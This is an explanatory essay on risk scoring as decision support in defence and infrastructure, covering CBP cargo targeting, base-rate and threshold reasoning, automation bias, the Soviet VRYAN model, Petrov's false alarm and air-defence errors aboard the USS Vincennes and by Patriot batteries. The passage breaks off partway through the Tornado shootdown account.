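# AI risk scoring as support for human decisions in defence and critical infrastructure

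## How a risk score can inform a decision without making it

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, scores or recommendations but does not carry out the decision. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence and propose targets. Operators of ports and power grids use them to find the few cases in thousands that need attention. Many of these systems produce a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the estimated likelihood or harm of some event. A case may be a ship, a cargo shipment, a stretch of power line or a person. Someone with command authority, meaning the recognised power to order an action and the responsibility for it, then decides whether to board the ship, open the container, cut the power or fire.

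Decision support software is older than the current wave of AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 1970s, when it relied heavily on intricate decision trees. The American colonel John Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the paper's account, the software sifts raw intelligence in the early steps of this cycle, then ranks possible actions for the person who decides. Machine learning has since let developers train such programs on examples instead of writing every rule. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) points out that a rule-based program, such as one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, always gives the same output for the same input. A learned model's path from input to output is often hard to follow. The paper also cautions that the word "support"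 assumes the software helps, when in some cases it appears to diminish the person's role.

Nordic Warden serves both defence and infrastructure. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European countries, switched it on in January 2025 after damage to the Estlink 2 power cable in the Baltic Sea. According to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, the software uses AI to calculate the risk from each vessel that enters one of 22 areas of interest, and it sends allies a warning when a ship looks dangerous. Governments rarely publish how such military scoring works, but auditors have described a comparable civilian security system in detail.

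### From cargo manifest to inspection order

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has used its Automated Targeting System since 1999, partly to identify sea cargo that might hide a terrorist weapon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the system several times. Together, GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012) and *Supply Chain Security* (2015) describe the whole process, from a shipper's paperwork to an officer's order.

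The raw data come largely from carriers and importers. Ocean carriers generally send their cargo manifests 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. Importers add ten more items, such as the country of origin, and carriers add two, covering each container's movements and its place on the ship. The system combines these filings with other sources into one record per shipment, which it compares with intelligence and law-enforcement data. Because the parties under scrutiny supply much of the information, it can contain deliberate lies as well as typing errors. Customs entry documents may also arrive several days after the ship, when the goods have already left the port.

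The model is a set of weighted rules. Some check for possible matches between the companies involved and known terrorists, and others check for missing information, such as an address. When a rule finds its risk factor, the program adds that rule's weight to the shipment's score. This calculation is easy to follow, but the weights may still be poor. Before CBP adopted new weights in early 2011, it worked out how they would affect its officers' workload, but GAO found that it did not check whether they were better than the old ones at identifying high-risk shipments. CBP first measured their performance 18 months later.

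CBP then sorts the scores into low, medium and high risk. A threshold is the score above which an organisation flags a case or acts on it. The high-risk threshold matters most here because the system automatically places every shipment that scores above it on hold. Late information can move a shipment's score above or below this threshold. For instance, proof that the importer belongs to a trusted-shipper programme can bring the score below it. From 2009 to 2013, about 11.6 million shipments a year reached the United States by sea, and fewer than 1 per cent of them scored as high risk.

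An officer, whom CBP calls a targeter, opens the record. If the display showed only "high risk", the targeter could not tell whether the shipment had passed the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin. Wood and colleagues count framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented sways the answer, among the basic dangers of decision-support software. CBP's targeters can, however, see which rules raised the score. At all six units that GAO visited for its 2012 audit, targeters described the score as a starting point. They ran web searches and looked beyond the system before deciding, and officers at one unit worried that further automation would leave their knowledge of local cargo unused.

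CBP's policy requires an examination of every high-risk shipment unless the targeter finds grounds to waive it, for example that the shipper merely resembles an entry on a terrorist watch list. GAO found that targeting units applied waivers inconsistently. CBP had listed standard categories of waiver without defining them, so officials used their own definitions, and one port might have released a shipment that another would have held for a scan.

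A container ordered for examination goes to a team with radiation detectors and X-ray or gamma-ray imaging. If the image shows an anomaly, officers unpack the container, and if they find contraband they seize the shipment. CBP must then record what happened, but its records were poor. GAO checked 40 shipments listed as waived and found that officers had waived only 28. Of another 40 listed as neither examined nor waived, only two were listed correctly. Five years earlier, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2010), the internal auditor of CBP's parent department, had found that 57 of 391 high-risk shipments lacked enough documents to support the officer's decision. Such poor records make it hard to learn whether a high score is a good indicator of risk, or whether officers' decisions improve on it.

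At sea, more has to happen between a risk score and an order to act, because a warning about a ship does not give anyone the right to board it. ACLED, an organisation that monitors conflict, notes that even sanctions against a vessel do not let a coastal state stop it in the state's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The state needs either a criminal investigation or reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel is flying a false flag. gCaptain's *Finland Practices Ship Boardings at Sea to Stop Undersea Sabotage* (2026) reported that Finnish authorities boarded and searched a target vessel in a live drill in September 2026. A risk score can help them choose which ship to look at, but the legal case for boarding has to come from facts about that ship.

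### Levels of automation

Engineers have long tried to define where support becomes control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Most later writers cite the version of the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

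| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
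| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Levels 2 to 4 are support, where the computer offers options and the person both chooses and acts. Level 5 is approval, which military writers call a human in the loop, where the machine acts only after a person approves. Level 6 is veto, or a human on the loop, where the machine acts unless a person stops it. Approval and veto systems can show the same recommendation and the same two buttons, but only the veto system acts if the person does nothing.

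A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system, so Parasuraman and his colleagues split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed each stage its own level. In CBP's cargo system, the gathering and scoring are almost entirely automatic. The hold is also automatic, and a targeter can only lift it afterwards, which puts it near level 7. People do the examination. The automatic hold is tolerable because it causes some delay but an officer can undo it. The same level of automation would be much harder to accept for a missile strike, because the damage can't be undone.

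There is some experimental support for keeping the last step with a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified a target while the pilot kept control over weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this division than under full automation, and the paper recommends the division on grounds of performance alone. But the levels on the scale are a weak guide to how well people will perform. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that models from human-factors research had been of little use in predicting performance. The scale is best used to name an arrangement, and the effects of that arrangement need testing where people will use it.

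### Formal authority and practical control

The scale also describes only formal authority, meaning who may say yes or no under the rules. It does not cover practical control, which is the ability to change what happens. Four questions help to distinguish the two: who sets the threshold, what happens if nobody responds, whether there is time to refuse, and whether the reviewer can see evidence independent of the score.

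Whoever sets the threshold decides which cases other people will look at. CBP's headquarters maintains the cargo rules, and targeters must review every medium-risk or high-risk shipment but need not review low-risk ones. They may hold a low-risk shipment on their own judgement, which gives them back some control, but only over shipments they have some reason to notice.

If nobody responds to a cargo alert, the hold should stay in place, so that the first result of an overworked office is delay rather than danger. If the default were to release the cargo, the same inattention would let it through. Designers choose the default long before a case arises, and in a busy control room it may determine the outcome of more cases than the people on duty do.

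The time a person has to refuse a system's recommendation depends on how fast events move and how many other cases are waiting. A cargo targeter can start work before the ship is loaded and continue during the voyage. An air-defence crew may have only seconds, and a ten-second window for a veto is of little use to an operator who needs a minute to find the relevant radar track. An analyst who must review two thousand alerts in a day also has only seconds for each.

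Independent evidence lets a reviewer discover that the score is wrong. An X-ray image of a container does not depend on the paperwork used to calculate the score, and a web search may turn up a fact that no rule looks for. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it can check the calculation but cannot learn that the data are false. The stakes are highest when the score concerns a person, as with Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants.

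### Why most flags can be wrong

Reviewers also need to know how often a flag is right. This depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the thing to be detected is present.

Suppose that a system screens 100,000 cases and that 1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are real threats. It detects 90 per cent of the real threats and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the harmless cases. The result is:

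- 900 true flags (90 per cent of 1,000)
- 100 missed threats
- 4,950 false flags (5 per cent of 99,000)
- 94,050 harmless cases that pass without a flag

Of the 5,850 flags the reviewers receive, 900 are right, or about 15 per cent. The detector is still reasonably good, since a flag raises the probability of a threat from 1 per cent to 15 per cent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. Most flags are wrong because there are so many harmless cases that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the threats do. For half the flags to be right at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

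The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If 10 per cent of cases were real threats, two flags in three would be correct. If only 10 cases in 100,000 were real threats, the system would catch nine of them but also raise about 5,000 false flags, so fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct. A test on a sample with many threats can therefore make the system look far more useful than it will be in service.

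A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. If all 5,850 flags go through another test with the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to the original detector's, about 810 true flags and 248 false ones remain. That makes 77 per cent of the remaining flags correct, although the two steps together miss 190 threats instead of 100. If the second check reads the same faulty records again, it tends to repeat the same mistakes, and most of the gain disappears. Human review is one form of second check, and at ten minutes a flag, reviewing all 5,850 takes 975 hours.

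Cargo screening is an extreme case. When GAO reported in 2012, nobody was known to have used a cargo container to transport a weapon of mass destruction. The base rate was too low to measure, so practically every high-risk flag was a false alarm for such weapons. CBP tracked the share of high-risk shipments found to contain a threat, but those threats were presumably of other kinds. CBP screened cargo anyway because such an attack, though unlikely, could be catastrophic.

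### Setting the threshold

That reasoning can be put exactly. Let p be the probability that a case is a real threat, C_false the cost of acting on a harmless case, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real threat alone. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, since it goes wrong only if the case is harmless. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. It is better to act when

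p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

and the two sides are equal at

p = C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

This is the action threshold. If both errors are equally bad, it is 50 per cent. It falls to 1 per cent if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 90 per cent if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. In the worked example, where a flag means a 15 per cent probability, acting on every flag makes sense only if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true if the action is an X-ray scan of a container. For an air strike, where C_false includes the deaths of people who were no threat, acting on a 15 per cent probability would be indefensible on almost any view.

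Data alone cannot determine how much worse a missed threat is than a false alarm. Somebody has to judge how many hours of delay, homes without power or lives lost because of false alarms would be as bad as one missed threat. Whoever sets the threshold makes that judgement, even if the number appears in a technical manual as a setting. An agency that sets its threshold according to how many flags its staff can handle also makes this judgement implicitly.

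Congress and the Department of Homeland Security have disagreed over how risky a shipping container must be before it is scanned. In 2007 Congress required scans at foreign ports of all US-bound containers by July 2012, which amounts to a risk threshold of zero. The department postponed the deadline to 2014 and then to 2016. GAO records that the secretary called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and a poor use of public money. The two sides could have agreed on everything, including the probability of an attack, except the cost of scanning harmless cargo.

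The simplifying assumption that correct decisions have no cost is rarely true. A justified inspection still takes up a crew and a berth, and a justified strike may still kill bystanders. If acting correctly has a cost of C_hit, the threshold rises to C_false / (C_false + C_miss − C_hit). The formula also treats each case separately, but an inspection team that opens one container has to leave another unopened.

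### What a probability can hide

The formula works only if p is a probability, and many risk scores are not probabilities. A cargo score is a sum of weights, so a shipment with twice the points is not necessarily twice as likely to hold a weapon. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the cases to which a well-calibrated system gives 20 per cent, about one in five turns out to be real.

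The threshold formula requires calibrated probabilities, but calibration alone does not make a system useful. In the worked example, a program that gave all 100,000 cases a probability of 1 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose among them. Checking calibration also requires reliable data on outcomes, and an agency that inspects mainly high-scoring cases learns very little about the rest.

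Even a calibrated risk score can leave out why the outcome is uncertain, and the right response depends on the reason. Suppose a display gives a vessel near a cable a 10 per cent risk of doing damage. The uncertainty may be due to chance, because ten in every hundred ships with that track and history do harm and nothing in the records separates them from the other ninety. The commander then has to weigh the odds. The uncertainty may instead come from missing or stale data, such as a last position report that is six hours old. In that case, an aircraft or patrol boat should take a fresh look. Or the ship may be of a kind that the training data never contained. The 10 per cent then has no relevant data behind it, and the sensible course is to set it aside.

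Bad position data are a practical problem in the Baltic. Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), one of Nordic Warden's sources. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, reports that falsified AIS data have become more frequent, but that other systems are also used to verify ships' positions. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for falsification in the AIS broadcasts themselves. It first picks out implausible jumps in position, then keeps an event only if several vessels appear to jump from one common area to another. This requirement reduces false alarms from single faulty records, but it may also discard cases in which only one ship was affected.

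New threats are harder to score because the model has no earlier cases to learn from. MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026) reports that Russian deep-sea submersibles rehearsed using a device for disabling cables near Svalbard in the spring of 2026. A program trained on the tracks of surface ships would be of little use against them, and its map might show no cause for alarm. Gaps in the training data can also make harmless people look like threats. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), considers software that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave. Such software may flag a disabled civilian as a danger if the training data has no examples of people who move that way. Greipl adds that this error is likely to go unnoticed when it fits what the decision-maker already believes.

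### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer orders a strike on something the system wrongly flagged as a threat. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Both could occur in the worked example, where the system raises 4,950 false alarms and misses 100 real threats. Omission errors are easier to overlook because there is no alert to review.

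The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. A low base rate makes this more likely. When 15 per cent of flagged cases are real threats, an officer who works through ten of them has almost a one in five chance of finding none. After a few such runs, anyone could conclude that the system is useless, even though a flagged case is still about 15 times as likely as an average one to be a real threat.

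Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The share of recommendations that people accept is a poor measure of it. According to CBP's own imperfect data, its officers examined the vast majority of high-risk shipments, and less than 10 per cent were waived or missed. The officers may have been deferring to the score, or sensibly choosing to examine shipments because a scan is cheap and a missed weapon would be catastrophic. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing which flags were right, so research on reliance depends heavily on experiments in which the experimenter already knows the correct answers.

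## The Soviet computer model of nuclear attack risk, and human control of nuclear launch

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies. Its officers called the programme RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents added a V at the front, for "surprise". American analysts used the longer name, VRYAN, for a computer model that scored Soviet strength against American strength. Most public knowledge of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials for the study, and the US government released a censored version in 2015.

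### A score for Soviet weakness

By the board's account, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979. Military and economic specialists built it on a database of 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly choosing the kinds of factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The program calculated a single number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Reports based on it reportedly went every month to the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body.

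| Score (United States = 100) | What it meant to the KGB |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The value reported for 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior to the United States |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of that point. But the board found no sign that the military had tied its operational plans to the model, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it. The board could not tell how much the score influenced the Politburo's thinking.

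The score measured the balance of power, not the probability of attack. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they treated a decline in the score as a sign of danger. A weakening Soviet economy could therefore bring the score closer to 40 without any change in American intentions. There had never been a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear power, so no one could use past cases to calibrate the danger level or show that a score of 39 was more dangerous than one of 45.

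The weakness was real, however. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, surviving Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. The board suspected that a numerical answer also appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. Soviet doctrine held that whichever side launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage, so anyone who believed the score had a reason to act early.

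### Reports that officers did not believe

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He made strategic military intelligence their top priority. In February 1983 headquarters sent standing instructions to its stations in NATO countries. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German intelligence files with commentary, describes seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to find possible evacuation sites, estimate how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the heads of churches and banks. A later catalogue listed 292 indicators, including some about the White House car park.

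The London station had to report every two weeks, even if it had nothing new. None of its political officers working on the programme believed an attack was imminent. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later explained that officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. The reports alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more.

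The board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle" and gave examples from 1984. In March the London station learned of a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent the story to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to a BBC report. Someone forwarded a story about a local campaign for blood donors because the instructions asked for evidence of blood drives, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting. The reports usually lacked specific sources and context, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell press stories from secret intelligence. Such items went into the programme's database, but it is unknown how much they affected the monthly score.

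Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how this practice can inflate an estimate of risk. Each report should multiply the odds of an attack by how often such a report would arrive before an attack, divided by how often it arrives in ordinary times. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial probability of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and that a certain kind of report would arrive in 90 per cent of the periods before an attack and in 30 per cent of ordinary periods. Each report would then triple the odds, and ten independent reports would raise the probability to about 98 per cent.

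If officers under pressure find something to report in 85 per cent of ordinary periods, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and ten reports raise the probability only to about 0.18 per cent. An analyst who still uses the old ratio will conclude that war is almost certain, even though headquarters' own demands produced most of the apparent evidence. The mistake is worse if several reports repeat the same news story.

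Some of the people running the programme saw the danger. Schaefer and colleagues quote Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, who spoke in August 1984 of "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, wrote after their meeting that analysts had to keep checking whether events really amounted to a crisis. The problem lay in what officers had to collect and how their superiors rewarded it, so neither man could have fixed it by improving the computer.

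### How close was war in 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year the exercise used new procedures and simulated a move through successive alert levels. The board reported an unusually strong Soviet response, in which aircrews moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter and some units went to 30 minutes' readiness. The Soviet air force also suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to gauge how worried they were. American intelligence had detected no large-scale Warsaw Pact preparations for war.

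The National Security Archive (2015), an American research organisation, published the report after a 12-year effort to have it released, and presented it as proof that the war scare was real. The historian Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Western evidence cannot settle what Soviet leaders believed. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he shows that East German officers knew the outline of the exercise in advance and told their superiors that it did not reflect NATO's view of the actual situation. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Miles also dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. The board could say only that the alert had evidently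 ended by 11 November.

Miles also disputes the role of RYaN. He describes it as a research project in 1983, and quotes the head of KGB foreign intelligence telling the East Germans, a month before the exercise, that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The KGB did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. This is hard to reconcile with a finished model that had been sending scores to the Politburo since 1979. The board may have combined two efforts under one name. Gordievsky described a large computer model of the balance of forces at the defence ministry, separate from the KGB's work on warning signs. Officers abroad could still collect and send alarming reports before the software to analyse them was ready.

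On present evidence, Miles has the better case about the top leadership. Nobody has produced a Soviet document showing that the Politburo expected an attack that week or considered striking first. His case is weaker on the danger lower in the chain of command. Many Soviet military and KGB files remain closed, and retired officials had reason to play down any panic. American intelligence released in 2021 suggests that the commander of a Soviet air army ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. An accident or a more aggressive American response could have been dangerous even if nobody in the Kremlin wanted war. VRYAN's 1984 score and the most vivid examples of inflated reporting came after the exercise, so they cannot explain the alert.

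US intelligence agencies also made an error of assessment in May 1984, when they declared that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict and treated the talk of war as propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board objected that the agencies had admitted, in the same estimate, to having inadequate information about the Soviet leadership's state of mind. The board wanted analysts to give each rival explanation two weights, one for its probability and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The action threshold rests on the same reasoning. In November 1983, American officers who saw signs of the Soviet alert chose not to raise their own forces' readiness. The board thought that they had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

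### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the warning false. The system was about a year old and gave at most 25 minutes' notice of an attack. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says Petrov broke protocol by not informing his superiors, but Miles writes that the General Staff accepted his conclusion straight away, which means he must have reported it.

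Petrov explained his reasons in later interviews. The system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve many more. He distrusted the satellites because they were new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he had not been certain. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov's judgement drew on knowledge that was not in the warning about how a nuclear war would probably start, how reliable the equipment was, and what a different kind of sensor showed.

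The episode shows that a person can stop a machine's error from going further, but not how reliably people do so. An officer who judged only half of all alarms correctly would have had an even chance of being right that night. An officer would have to judge 29 alarms in a row correctly to show, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, that he was right more than nine times in ten. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have a perfect record until the first real attack, when he would make a catastrophic omission error.

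Miles takes the General Staff's quick agreement as a sign that it did not expect an American attack and that Soviet officials had limited confidence in their own technology. The second explanation is less reassuring for the future, because Petrov might have found the warning harder to reject if the system had been accurate for ten years rather than new and unproven. A more reliable system gives fewer false alarms, but its operators have more reason to believe the ones that remain.

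### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is political and has no means of verification. The following month, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must require positive human action. The policy does not ban any particular system. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it.

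These commitments mainly cover the decision to launch and its execution. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, committing the US to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. "Informing" could cover warning and assessment, but the review did not define which actions are critical or what the person must be able to see. A later administration can also change the policy.

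The Soviet Union of 1983 would have met the standard set in Lima. The board believed that no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that only the top leadership could release the codes needed to unlock the missiles. In a surprise attack, those leaders would have had at most about ten minutes to confer, agree and give orders. They had full formal authority, but they could hardly have examined how the warning had been produced in that time.

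AI could enter this process well before the launch decision. It could choose which satellite signals reach the watch officer, summarise thousands of intelligence reports, or estimate the probability that an attack is under way. It might also recognise a reflection that an older program would mistake for a missile. But developers have no data from real nuclear missile attacks to train or test such software, so they must rely on simulations and on assumptions about how an enemy would behave. A person would still decide whether to launch, as the Lima statement requires, but if the software merged satellite and radar data into a single score, an officer in Petrov's position might no longer see that the two disagreed.

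## Air defence errors: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

Stanislav Petrov had minutes to weigh a satellite warning against other evidence. An air-defence crew may have less than a minute, and the aircraft on its screen may be friendly or civilian. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, had correct data about an airliner but mistook it for an attacking fighter. In 2003 crews of Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, accepted false missile warnings and shot down a British and an American aircraft.

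### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus was 27 minutes late on a routine flight to Dubai, with about 290 people aboard. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded the radar data on tape, so investigators could compare it with what the crew reported.

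The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and his superiors' comments. The table follows the report's timeline, with times in Greenwich Mean Time and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft at 47 miles, sending civil code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy"; another checks the airline schedule |
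| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet and climbing | Several operators follow the aircraft on their consoles |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles | The ship sends its first radio warning and gets no answer |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only the civil code | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship plans to fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
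| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire and warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet; then 14 miles, 12,000 feet | A sailor reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | Launch with the aircraft at 10 miles and 12,950 feet; impact at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | The captain turns the firing key |

Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent most of that time fighting the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment around the control room. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, judged that Rogers had less than a minute to decide whether to fire.

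The F-14 label probably came from a stray signal. Aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and the supervisor saw a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed his query at Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner's symbol moved across his screen. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis computers, which matched each reply to a particular aircraft, held only the civil code for the airliner.

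The second error concerned altitude. The four large screens in front of the commanders could not show live altitude, so anyone who wanted it had to read a small text display on a console. Rogers usually left that to his operators. In the last half-minute before the decision, the sailor who coordinated the air picture reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The senior air-warfare officer passed this report on to Rogers without checking the display in front of him. He later said he "had no reason to doubt" the operators.

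Two Navy medical officers suggested that the coordinator had become so sure of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to match what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator had called out only the shrinking range and his listeners had mistaken the numbers for altitude. The crew's memories are not reliable enough to settle the question, since several crew members recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the falling airliner reached only 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

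Experience may also have misled the crew. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet in one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic control centre in the region. Crews challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so their experience made unknown aircraft seem far more likely to be military than they were. For a plane that left a shared military and civilian airfield during a battle, the right base rate lay somewhere between the military share of challenges and the military share of all traffic, and nobody had worked it out.

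### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The climb is well established, but Aegis's identification of the aircraft as civilian is not. Aegis recorded a position, a speed, a rising altitude and a Mode III code. Iranian military aircraft had used Mode III and flown along civil air routes before, and the ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew therefore had no identification of an airliner from Aegis to overrule. The operators themselves labelled the aircraft on their screens, first as "assumed enemy" and then as "F-14".

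Fogarty, Crowe and Crist differed on whether correct data would have saved the flight. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Crowe doubted it, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked and this one was flying straight at the ship without answering. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. The best evidence against Crowe's view comes from the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, whose captain judged the same aircraft harmless. He considered how close it would pass to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. But he was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for him. Two of his crew had recognised it as a regular airline flight, but their superior did not recall hearing them say so.

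The evidence is thin for Kahn and colleagues' view of Vincennes as a case of harm from a bias against automation. Nobody aboard is on record as distrusting Aegis, and the officers who ignored their altitude displays were trusting colleagues who they assumed had read them. The F-14 report even involved too much faith in a machine reading, since the supervisor took one code on a secondary display as proof. The crew unknowingly discarded correct data, which is different from algorithm aversion.

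### The Tornado and the F/A-18

A Patriot battery's computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were tasked with shooting down ballistic missiles and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

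Early on 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards the battery. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered those from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

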